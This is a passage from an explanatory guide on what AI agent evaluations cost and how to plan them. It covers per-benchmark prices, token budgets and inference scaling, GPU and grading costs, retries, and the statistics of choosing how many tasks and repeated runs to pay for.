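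A higher score on a small benchmark may not be a real improvement. Srinivasan and Menzies compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one and found that 27 of 35 gains in accuracy were too small to distinguish statistically from chance. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, an agent that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 percentage points below the leader, which cost $170.78, and even that gap wasn't statistically significant. The leader may still be better, but 48 tasks are too few to establish whether it is worth five times the price.

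### The same tasks with different agents

Exgentic found a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations, so an estimate taken from a different setup can be far too low or too high. An evaluator who budgets $100 based on the cheapest configuration would pay $3,300 to run the most expensive one.

Keeping the scaffold the same removes part of this uncertainty. OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, runs many models through that agent on five benchmarks and publishes the results as the OpenHands Index. It chose the benchmarks to match the work that users of its cloud service most often request. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected these costs per pass from the index in June:

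| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing issues) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 (building software from scratch) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA (gathering information) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (front-end work) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |
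| All five | 1,736 | $5,699 | $3,095 | $2,747 |

No model is consistently the cheapest. Claude costs slightly less than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but almost 11 times as much on GAIA, so a team that applied the cost ratio from SWE-bench Verified to GAIA would be wrong by a factor of about 11. Gemini is the most expensive of the three on both 500-task benchmarks and by far the cheapest on Commit0.

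Here, paying more did sometimes get a better score. A June snapshot on Hugging Face lists average scores of 65.9 for GPT-5.5 and 57.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 costing about $350 more in total. OpenHands tested the two models with different versions of its software, so the scaffold wasn't identical. At the low end of the price range, Michelini and Neubig, in *The OpenHands Index*, describe a DeepSeek model as "very solid" at a tenth of Claude's price.

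EarthVerse, from August 2026, has an even wider range on a single benchmark. It contains 405 tasks, and an agent typically needs about 17 rounds to find the relevant files, do the calculations and write up its answer. These are five of the ten costs that Cui and colleagues report:

| Model | Main score | Tokens per task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0 | 161,600 | $3,272 |
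| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7 | 205,900 | $2,502 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.1 | 182,600 | $1,109 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.2 | 477,000 | $966 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 59.7 | 70,100 | $43 |

The dollar figures reported for EarthVerse are probably much too high. Fable 5 used 161,600 tokens per task, or 65.4 million over the whole benchmark. The reported cost multiplies that total by $50 per million, apparently the price of output tokens, which gives about $3,270. But most of an agent's tokens are input. If 95% of Fable 5's tokens were input, and input cost $10 per million as it did for Fable 5.1, the pass would cost about $785 before any cache discount. The token counts are therefore a better starting point for budgeting a run.

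The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since the same method applies to all of them. Fable 5 cost ten times as much as Haiku per token but only 3.4 times as much per pass, because Haiku used three times as many tokens. Terra came within two points of Sol's score at 44% of the cost.

### Evaluations that need their own GPUs

When the task is to train a model or rerun an experiment, GPU costs are easier to predict than token costs. Benchmarks usually set a time limit, so the evaluator can multiply it by the number of tasks, the number of GPUs and the hourly rate.

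In the standard example, MLE-bench, one pass with o1-preview cost about $5,500 in 2024, including $2,700 for GPUs. The Hugging Face survey estimates that testing six models three times each would have cost nearly $100,000, excluding grading and retries.

Based on published counts, the tokens that o1-preview used would cost $1,620 at GPT-6.2 Astra's November 2026 prices, without caching. If GPU rental still costs $1.50 an hour, the whole pass would cost $4,320. This estimate assumes that a current agent would use as many tokens as o1-preview did. It might take many more steps in the 24 hours it has for each competition, and only a pilot would show how many.

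Other benchmarks need less hardware. A pass through METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, takes 56 to 336 hours on H100 GPUs. In ResearchGym, agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods, with up to 24 hours on one GPU and $10 of model usage per task. Three passes through its five tasks take about 360 GPU-hours and cost $540 to $1,260, according to the survey.

PaperBench also gives the agent a GPU, but most of the cost is model usage. Model usage with o1 cost about $8,000, while the GPU time costs $360 (12 hours for each of the 20 papers, at $1.50 an hour).

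Depending on the judge model, grading can be a modest extra or the largest item in the budget. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria, an average of 416 per paper. Grading all 20 papers cost $1,320 with o3-mini and would have cost about $16,600 with o1. A team using a long rubric should therefore estimate the judge's cost before running the evaluation, and check on a few papers whether the cheaper judge agrees with the more expensive one.

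OpenAI also released a smaller version, PaperBench Code-Dev, for groups that couldn't afford the full one. It grades the code without running it, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results. This halves the usage cost to about $4,000 and lowers the cost of grading with o3-mini from $66 to $10 per paper. The survey gives PaperBench's usage in dollars, not tokens, so the full version's $8,000 can't be repriced for a current model the way MLE-bench's cost can.

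### Budgeting for crashes, retries and virtual machines

As with any suite, a budget for agents should start from a pilot, but the team should average the cost of the runs, not the number of steps. With the 2,000-token steps from the first example, a 50-step run on GPT-6 Astra costs $4.95 and a 150-step run costs about $34, including the surcharge on long requests. The two runs average about $19.70, but a 100-step run costs $14.90, so a budget based on the average number of steps would be about a quarter too low.

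The pilot tasks should also be a random sample. In the recalculated HAL data, the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 per run and medium ones cost $2.59. Srinivasan and Menzies found that sampling only medium tasks underestimated the cost of a full pass by about 20%, while random sampling was typically within 2%.

Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the model. On three HAL benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some scaffolds hide the errors caused by exceeding this limit, so the evaluation software records a wrong answer when the agent never got a reply.

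Before the evaluation, the team should write down which failed runs it will repeat. It should rerun a task if the machine crashed or the provider refused the request, but not if the agent ran out of time. Running out of time is a result, and repeating only the failures would inflate the score. Unfinished runs can be common. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents had between 5 and 20 minutes with a GPU, and 62% to 95% of runs finished, depending on the task.

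If 10% of attempts crash and the team repeats each failed run until it completes, 300 completed runs take about 333 attempts. A crash halfway through a 100-step run costs only a third as much as a full run because later steps cost more, so budgeting every crash at full price leaves some margin.

Each attempt also needs a computer. HAL's software ran hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Running machines in parallel costs about the same as running the tasks one after another, if each machine shuts down when its task ends. At the 36 cents an hour that OpenAI charges for a small sandbox, 100 machines left running by mistake would cost $1,728 over two days. HAL's software enforces time limits and deletes each machine automatically. Delays matter more on GPU machines, because the rental continues while the agent waits for the model to answer.

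The last allowance is for a pass whose results can't be used. HAL's team spent $1,000 testing an agent from TAU-bench's official code, then had to discard the results because the agent's worked examples included actual test tasks. Reading the logs of a small trial might have revealed the problem for a few dollars.

Here is a budget for a benchmark of 100 tasks with three runs each. Every run takes 100 steps and two hours, and automatic tests do the grading:

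| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 300 runs × $14.90 | $4,470 |
| Crashed attempts | 33.3 attempts × $14.90 | $497 |
| Virtual machines | 333 attempts × 2 hours × 36 cents | $240 |
| Reserve for one invalid pass | 100 runs × ($14.90 + 72 cents) | $1,562 |
| Total | | $6,769 |

The total is about 50% more than the cost of model usage alone. The crash rate is an assumption, which the team should replace with the rate from its pilot. The team should also check its spending limits before the start date. When HAL ran, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier, so a $6,769 evaluation on one of its models would have needed special approval or a second month.

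## Setting the token budget

The $6,769 estimate for 100 agent tasks was based on an assumed 100 steps per run. Real agents often continue until they solve the task, give up or reach a limit set by the evaluator. A low token budget keeps the cost down, but it makes the model fail some tasks it could have solved with more tokens.

### The score depends on the budget

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens each, and the evaluator records how many tokens it uses to solve each one. It solves 30 tasks within 2.5 million tokens, 45 within 10 million and 55 within 50 million, so its score is 30%, 45% or 55%, depending on the budget. If the success rate is still rising at 50 million tokens, 55% is only a lower limit on what the agent can do.

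One set of runs is enough to draw this curve, because the evaluator can count any success that took more than 10 million tokens as a failure at that budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, caps each run in dollars and calculates the success rate at every lower cost from the same runs.

This shortcut assumes that the agent would have done the same things with a smaller budget. METR points out in a note on capability metrics that people work differently when they have a week for a job than when they have a day, though it is unclear how large this effect is for agents. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* didn't know their budgets, so the shortcut is safe there. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents could check how many tokens and how much time they had left, so a smaller budget might have changed their approach from the start.

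How tokens are counted can triple the length of a run. *Agent in a Bottle* allowed 5 million weighted tokens per run, with each output token counting as two and each cached input token as a tenth. With the 2,000-token steps from the earlier example, an agent would reach about step 70 on a budget of 5 million unweighted tokens and about step 210 on the weighted budget.

### What larger budgets revealed

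The best evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study that ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. Each model attempted each task five times under two conditions. In one, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part so that it could keep working.

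| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
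| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range, which makes the software benchmarks look less sensitive to the budget than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the improvement therefore comes within the range evaluators already use, and a team at the low end would miss it.

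On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it rests on only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

The effect was clearest on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which are short, self-contained security challenges. Models solved about 8% of them only after using 10 million tokens or more. That is roughly six tasks in a suite of 70 to 80, so the share could easily differ in another set of tasks.

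The budget also affects a model's *80% time horizon*, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the growth trend in horizons for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, as AISI had estimated earlier from data covering a longer period, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every 2.9 months.

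Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains why a fixed budget cuts them off first. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly a power law:

> tokens needed = constant × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, this formula gives 16 million to 40 million for a 20-hour task. One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The budget should be well above the formula's result, because the formula was fitted to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and a typical run needs more.

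AISI also suggests, as a rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. This rises faster than the formula, which multiplies tokens by at most 60 between a minute and an hour. Evaluators would do better to measure token use in a few successful runs on their own tasks and scale up from there.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

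An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can let one run use them all or give ten independent runs 1 million each. The long run gives the agent time to find and fix its mistakes. The short runs give it ten fresh starts, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad approach. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at equal total tokens and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded:

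| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

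Splitting the token budget into several short runs helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the three benchmarks where the agent works in a computer environment, short runs beat a single long run only near the largest budget, when each run was long enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and the three newest scored lower on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one.

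Evaluations that use the same number of tokens can still differ in cost, though. In the earlier example on GPT-6 Astra, one run of 100 steps used 10.1 million input tokens and cost $14.90. About the same number of input tokens is enough for ten runs of 31 steps each, or 310 steps in total, because short runs resend much less text. The ten runs together cost about $24.80 because they contain more new input and more output. A comparison at equal dollars would therefore favour the single long run more than the table does.

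Counting the best of ten attempts can also inflate the score, because the maximum over several noisy runs overestimates what a model can do. *The Capability Frontier* corrects for this and for the underestimate that comes from using a single run. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, a model given ten attempts at an impossible task has an 18% chance of passing. A user with ten answers still has to work out which one is right, which is easy for code with tests but much harder for medical advice.

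### What a larger budget costs

The cost of a larger budget depends on the average price per token. At GPT-6.2 Astra's November 2026 prices, usage that is 96% cached input, 3% new input and 1% output costs $1.02 per million tokens, compared with $8.32 without caching.

At a round $1 per million, the most that AISI's 78 tasks could cost is:

| Token budget per task | One attempt at each task | Ten attempts at each task |
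|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $195 | $1,950 |
| 10 million | $780 | $7,800 |
| 50 million | $3,900 | $39,000 |

The actual cost is usually below the ceiling set by the token budget because successful runs stop early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, one attempt at all 78 tasks would cost $780, a fifth of the ceiling.

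Failures account for most of the spending, so a weak model can cost more to test than a strong one with the same token prices. Suppose both models use 5 million tokens on each task they solve and the full 50 million on each task they fail, at $1 per million tokens. Testing a strong model that solves 62 of the 78 tasks costs $1,110, while testing a weak one that solves only 23 costs $2,865.

These savings require software that recognises a correct answer and ends the run. Without it, an agent can keep working on a task it has already solved. McFadyen and colleagues limited this waste by ending a run when a judge model found three equivalent answers in a row. Their main experiment had 23,880 runs with a combined budget of about 329 billion tokens. Using the whole budget would cost $329,000 at $1 per million tokens, but most runs stopped before reaching their limit.

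### Three very large budgets

In the best-known expensive test, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 attempted ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that on 100 private tasks, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Total usage rose from 33.5 million tokens to 5.7 billion. Each sample was about 56,000 tokens long in both cases, so the extra cost came entirely from running more attempts in parallel.

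The estimated cost of the larger test has changed twice since then. ARC Prize first put it at about $3,000 per task. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that ARC Prize raised the estimate in spring 2025 to possibly $30,000. ARC Prize now lists $4,560 per task for the larger test and $26 for the smaller one, using the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The number of tokens did not change. At the current figures, raising the score by 11.8 points cost about $453,000.

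MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has even larger budgets for long serial work, in which an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. In the original paper, each attempt could use up to 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs. The leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. At $1 per million tokens, evaluating one model could cost up to $900,000.

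The time limit probably keeps the cost far below that. One of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, or about $137 a day. At that rate, a seven-day attempt would cost $958, and 90 of them would cost about $86,000. Some successful attempts cost much less. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The original programs were probably in the models' training data, so unfamiliar software of the same size might need more tokens.

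In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on its hardest simulated company network to date. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost and time per run as $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost an estimated $50. If the median is close to the average, all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs together cost about $2,000, which is little for a test that took five months to build.

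If those runs also cost about $1 per million tokens, a typical run used roughly 170 million tokens. A budget of 50 million, which was large in March, would have stopped most of them before they finished, and the model would have appeared to fail a test that it can pass every time.

### Large budgets and realistic ones

Large budgets are most justified when an evaluation is meant to detect danger. A government or a well-funded criminal group can spend far more than $10 on a task. Token prices also fall, so an attempt that is expensive today may become affordable within the period the evaluation is supposed to cover. AISI warns that an underfunded test could leave a model below a risk threshold that it would cross with more tokens.

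It is also becoming harder to know how many tokens are enough. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two ways a model can benefit from extra compute. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably improved only up to the amount of compute they had used per task in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that amount, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*. He sets the starting point for extrapolation, N, so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. This keeps a few unusual tasks from distorting the measure.

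Tillman describes compute extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier part of the curve predicted. If the curve predicted a rise from 50% to 60% at ten times N and the model reached 55%, the slope there is 0.5. Outside evaluators usually don't know N, so they can't tell in advance whether a budget is modest or far beyond anything used in training. Tillman thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains.

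Evaluators have good reasons to stop earlier. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the last. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* uses plots of benchmark scores against tokens used to argue that performance eventually levels off. That evidence is weaker than AISI's because the plots compare different models, not the same model at larger budgets. A low cap can also keep a test useful. METR notes that AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one analysis because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

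The most practical objection to large token budgets is that nobody would pay for some of the results. For comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude o3's $456,000 result.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a better test than the size of the bill. A model may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job, or because it is spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. The difference is large in the examples above, assuming $100 an hour and a 40-hour week for the skilled workers:

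| Task | AI cost | Human cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzle, o3 with 1,024 samples | $4,560 | $5 | 91,200% |
| ARC-AGI puzzle, o3 with 6 samples | $26 | $5 | 520% |
| 14-hour cyber task at 50 million tokens | up to $50 | $1,400 | up to 3.6% |
| MirrorCode bioinformatics toolkit | $251 | $8,000 to $68,000 | 0.4% to 3% |

By this measure, 50 million tokens is a cheap budget for a 14-hour task. The low caps on many benchmarks are unrealistic, since few employers would abandon a $1,400 job after spending $2.50 on it.

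A single cap for every task is hard to defend for the same reason. At $1 per million, 2.5 million tokens cost more than a person's time on a one-minute task, but only about 0.1% as much as a person's time on a 20-hour task. An evaluator could instead set each budget at a fixed share of the human cost. A 5% share, for example, would allow 5 million tokens for a one-hour task and 100 million for a 20-hour one. METR goes further with the *expenditure horizon*, the highest spending at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. Finding this horizon also requires a cost curve for people, which is expensive to measure.

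Another way to choose is by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. AISI recommends calculating it at several budgets and looking for the lowest point. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts at $1 per million tokens:

| Token budget | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 5 | $248 | $49.50 |
| 10 million | 30 | $860 | $28.67 |
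| 50 million | 45 | $3,285 | $73.00 |

A company deciding whether to use the agent would choose a budget of 10 million tokens, where the cost per success is lowest. A safety evaluator who stopped there would miss a third of the successes. Those 15 successes cost about $162 each, which someone who badly wants the result may be willing to pay. A risk assessment therefore needs a larger budget, though the lowest cost per success is worth reporting beside the full curve.

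### Signs that the budget was too small

The most direct check is whether the score was still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with:

> growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log10(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a result below 1 counted as levelling off. By this standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the narrow cyber tasks at 50 million.

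The threshold is strict, allowing a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two runs that first succeed in the second half of their budget are enough to exceed it. With FrontierMath's 12 tasks, one is enough. On a small benchmark, the formula therefore mostly checks whether any run succeeded that late, which can depend on luck.

If agents don't know their token budgets, the share of runs that reached the limit is the most a larger budget could add to the success rate. If 5% of runs were cut off, for example, the success rate can't rise by more than 5 points. On Terminal-Bench, the limit ended 34.5% of runs without feedback and 13.2% of runs with it, so a larger budget could help considerably. On HealthBench, it ended at most 0.5% of runs.

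The evaluator should also check whether something other than the token budget stopped the runs. A limit on steps or time can flatten the curve even when tokens remain, and so can a scaffold that loses track of earlier work. A flat curve at a low score is more suspect than one near the top. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos had already completed most of the steps.

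If the scaffold can resume a saved run, the evaluator can extend just the runs that were cut off. Suppose 20 of the 78 cyber tasks reached a limit of 10 million tokens. Continuing them to 50 million would cost at most $800, compared with up to $3,900 for rerunning the whole suite at the higher limit.

A reader who has only the published score can compare the token budget with how long the tasks take people. If the hardest tasks take people 20 hours and the agent had 2 million tokens, failure on those tasks is very weak evidence about the model's ability.

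## Choosing how many tasks and repeated runs to pay for

A token budget limits the cost of a single run. The evaluator also has to decide how many runs to pay for, and whether to use them for new tasks or for repeating the same ones. Both make the score more precise, but usually by different amounts.

### The margin of error around a score

Suppose a model would solve half of all the software problems an evaluator could give it. Given 50 of them, it probably won't solve exactly 25, for the same reason that 50 coin tosses rarely produce exactly 25 heads. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured score and the true success rate:

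> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks, each run once. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, and evaluators usually report that distance as the *95% margin*. At 50% success and $10 per run, the formula gives:

| Tasks | Cost | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 | 7.1 points | ±14 points |
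| 100 | $1,000 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | $5,000 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 2,000 | $20,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The margin is widest at a 50% success rate. At 90%, 100 tasks give a margin of ±5.9 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The method treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Few benchmarks are random samples, so the standard error accounts for chance variation in which questions were chosen, but not for a benchmark being systematically easier than the work it represents.

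The 1.96 rule also fails on small benchmarks. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known success rates and found that the usual 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives a range of 84% to 100% for the same result. Standard statistics software calculates it, so using it costs nothing extra.

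### Differences between tasks and luck within a task

A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third run of an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software. An evaluator who ran the task only once could have reported either score. Benchmark scores depend on luck both in which tasks the benchmark includes and in how each run goes.

Statisticians measure both kinds of luck as a *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. The between-task variance reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model. The within-task variance reflects how much a single result differs from the model's average on the same task. For K runs of each of n tasks:

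> variance of the score = (between + within ÷ K) ÷ n

The standard error is the square root of the result. For pass-or-fail tasks at 50% success, the two variances add up to 0.25. Suppose the between-task variance is 0.15, the within-task variance is 0.10 and each run costs $10:

| Plan | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | $1,000 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | $5,000 | 4.1 points |
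| 500 tasks, one run each | $5,000 | 2.2 points |

Spending the extra $4,000 on repeated runs reduces the standard error by less than a fifth, while spending it on new tasks reduces it by more than half. New tasks reduce both the within-task and between-task parts of the error, but repeated runs reduce only the within-task part. Even unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks would leave a standard error of 3.9 points.

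Reports can understate the standard error by counting repeated runs as separate tasks. Treating the 500 results from the second plan as independent, for example, gives 2.2 points, about half the true value.

The team can estimate the two variances from a pilot. If it runs each task twice, the within-task variance is half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. In the example, 20 of 100 tasks would pass once and fail once. Subtracting the within-task variance from p × (1 − p) gives the between-task variance.

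*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, each run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11 and a between-task variance about as large. For Devstral-2, a stronger model run with a different scaffold, the within-task variance is about 0.06 and the between-task variance about 0.17.

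The spread between identical passes understates the margin of error, because every pass uses the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview's passes varied by 1.5 points, but a single pass has a standard error of about 2.1 points as an estimate of the model's score on software problems in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises the error bars published with Terminal-Bench for counting only the variation between runs.

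### When repeats are worth the money

Repeated runs are worth paying for when only the tasks in the benchmark matter. For example, a company may want to know how an agent handles 100 specific reports that the company produces every month. The between-task variance then drops out, and the variance of the average score is the within-task variance ÷ (n × K). In the example, one run of each task gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and five runs give 1.4.

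A team doesn't have to repeat every task to account for variation between runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) took recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and treated five runs of each of 880 tasks as the full evaluation. They asked how best to estimate the full score from only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. Choosing the 1,100 at random would leave about 24% of the tasks with no runs at all. Their method instead takes one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. It uses those 220 pairs to estimate how often repeated runs disagree, and therefore how much the unseen runs could change the score. The resulting 95% range for the score was narrower than with random selection in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The range applies only to the planned runs of those 880 tasks.

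A team may also run out of tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The best plan was to spend money on new questions until none were left, and then on rewording the existing ones. Rewording a question can be more useful than repeating it exactly because it also averages out the effect of one particular prompt.

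New tasks are rarely free, and the example above left out the cost of writing them. If a new task costs more than a run, the most efficient number of runs per task is:

> K = √((within ÷ between) × (cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run))

In the earlier chemistry example, each question cost $40 to write and 51 cents to run. With the variances assumed here, a team testing only one model should run each question about seven times. If the team tests ten models, the writing cost falls to $4 per question for each model, and the best number of runs falls to about two. For an agent task that costs $40 to write and $10 per run, the best number for a single model is between one and two.

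A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses each token. Miller advises against setting it to zero to save on repeated runs, because this changes the behaviour under test. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and the variation between runs was the same at both settings. Some randomness remains at zero because the software that serves the model processes requests in varying groups and rounds numbers slightly differently each time.

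### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that each question gives independent information. But many benchmarks include groups of questions about the same text or built from the same template, and a model that does well on one question in such a group often does well on the rest.

Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in several languages, the standard error almost doubled.

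For groups of equal size, a short formula gives the number of independent questions that a sample is worth:

> effective questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on grade-school maths problems made from templates, where ρ was about 0.74. The formula implies that ten variants of each of ten templates are worth about 13 independent questions, although the evaluator pays for 100. Scores from such samples had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 different templates. Going from five variants per template to ten lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

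The problem is much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from just two of the projects gave about the same precision as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Qiu could predict this loss from the published results of ten earlier agents, and results from three were almost enough. A team can often use published results in this way to plan its sample without paying for a pilot. No such results existed for the maths problems, and the pilot took 2,560 model calls while the evaluation took only 1,600, so the pilot was worth running only if the team could reuse its estimate for later models.

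### Comparing two models

Most evaluations compare a model with an older one or a competitor. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score because chance affects both. If two models each answer a separate set of 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of ±4.4 points, but the difference has a margin of ±6.2 points.

A *paired comparison* gives both models the same questions and compares their results question by question. This reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores at no extra cost. Hard questions lower both scores, so the difficulty of the sample partly cancels out. The benefit grows with the correlation between the two sets of results. If each model has a 50% success rate, exactly one of them will be right on about half the questions when their results are uncorrelated, but on only about a quarter when the correlation is 0.5.

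To plan a comparison, the team chooses the smallest difference it wants to detect and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting that difference if it exists. For 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, Miller's formula at 50% success becomes:

> questions per model = 7.85 × 0.5 × (1 − correlation) ÷ difference²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. For a 3-point difference, the difference is 0.03. With one run per question:

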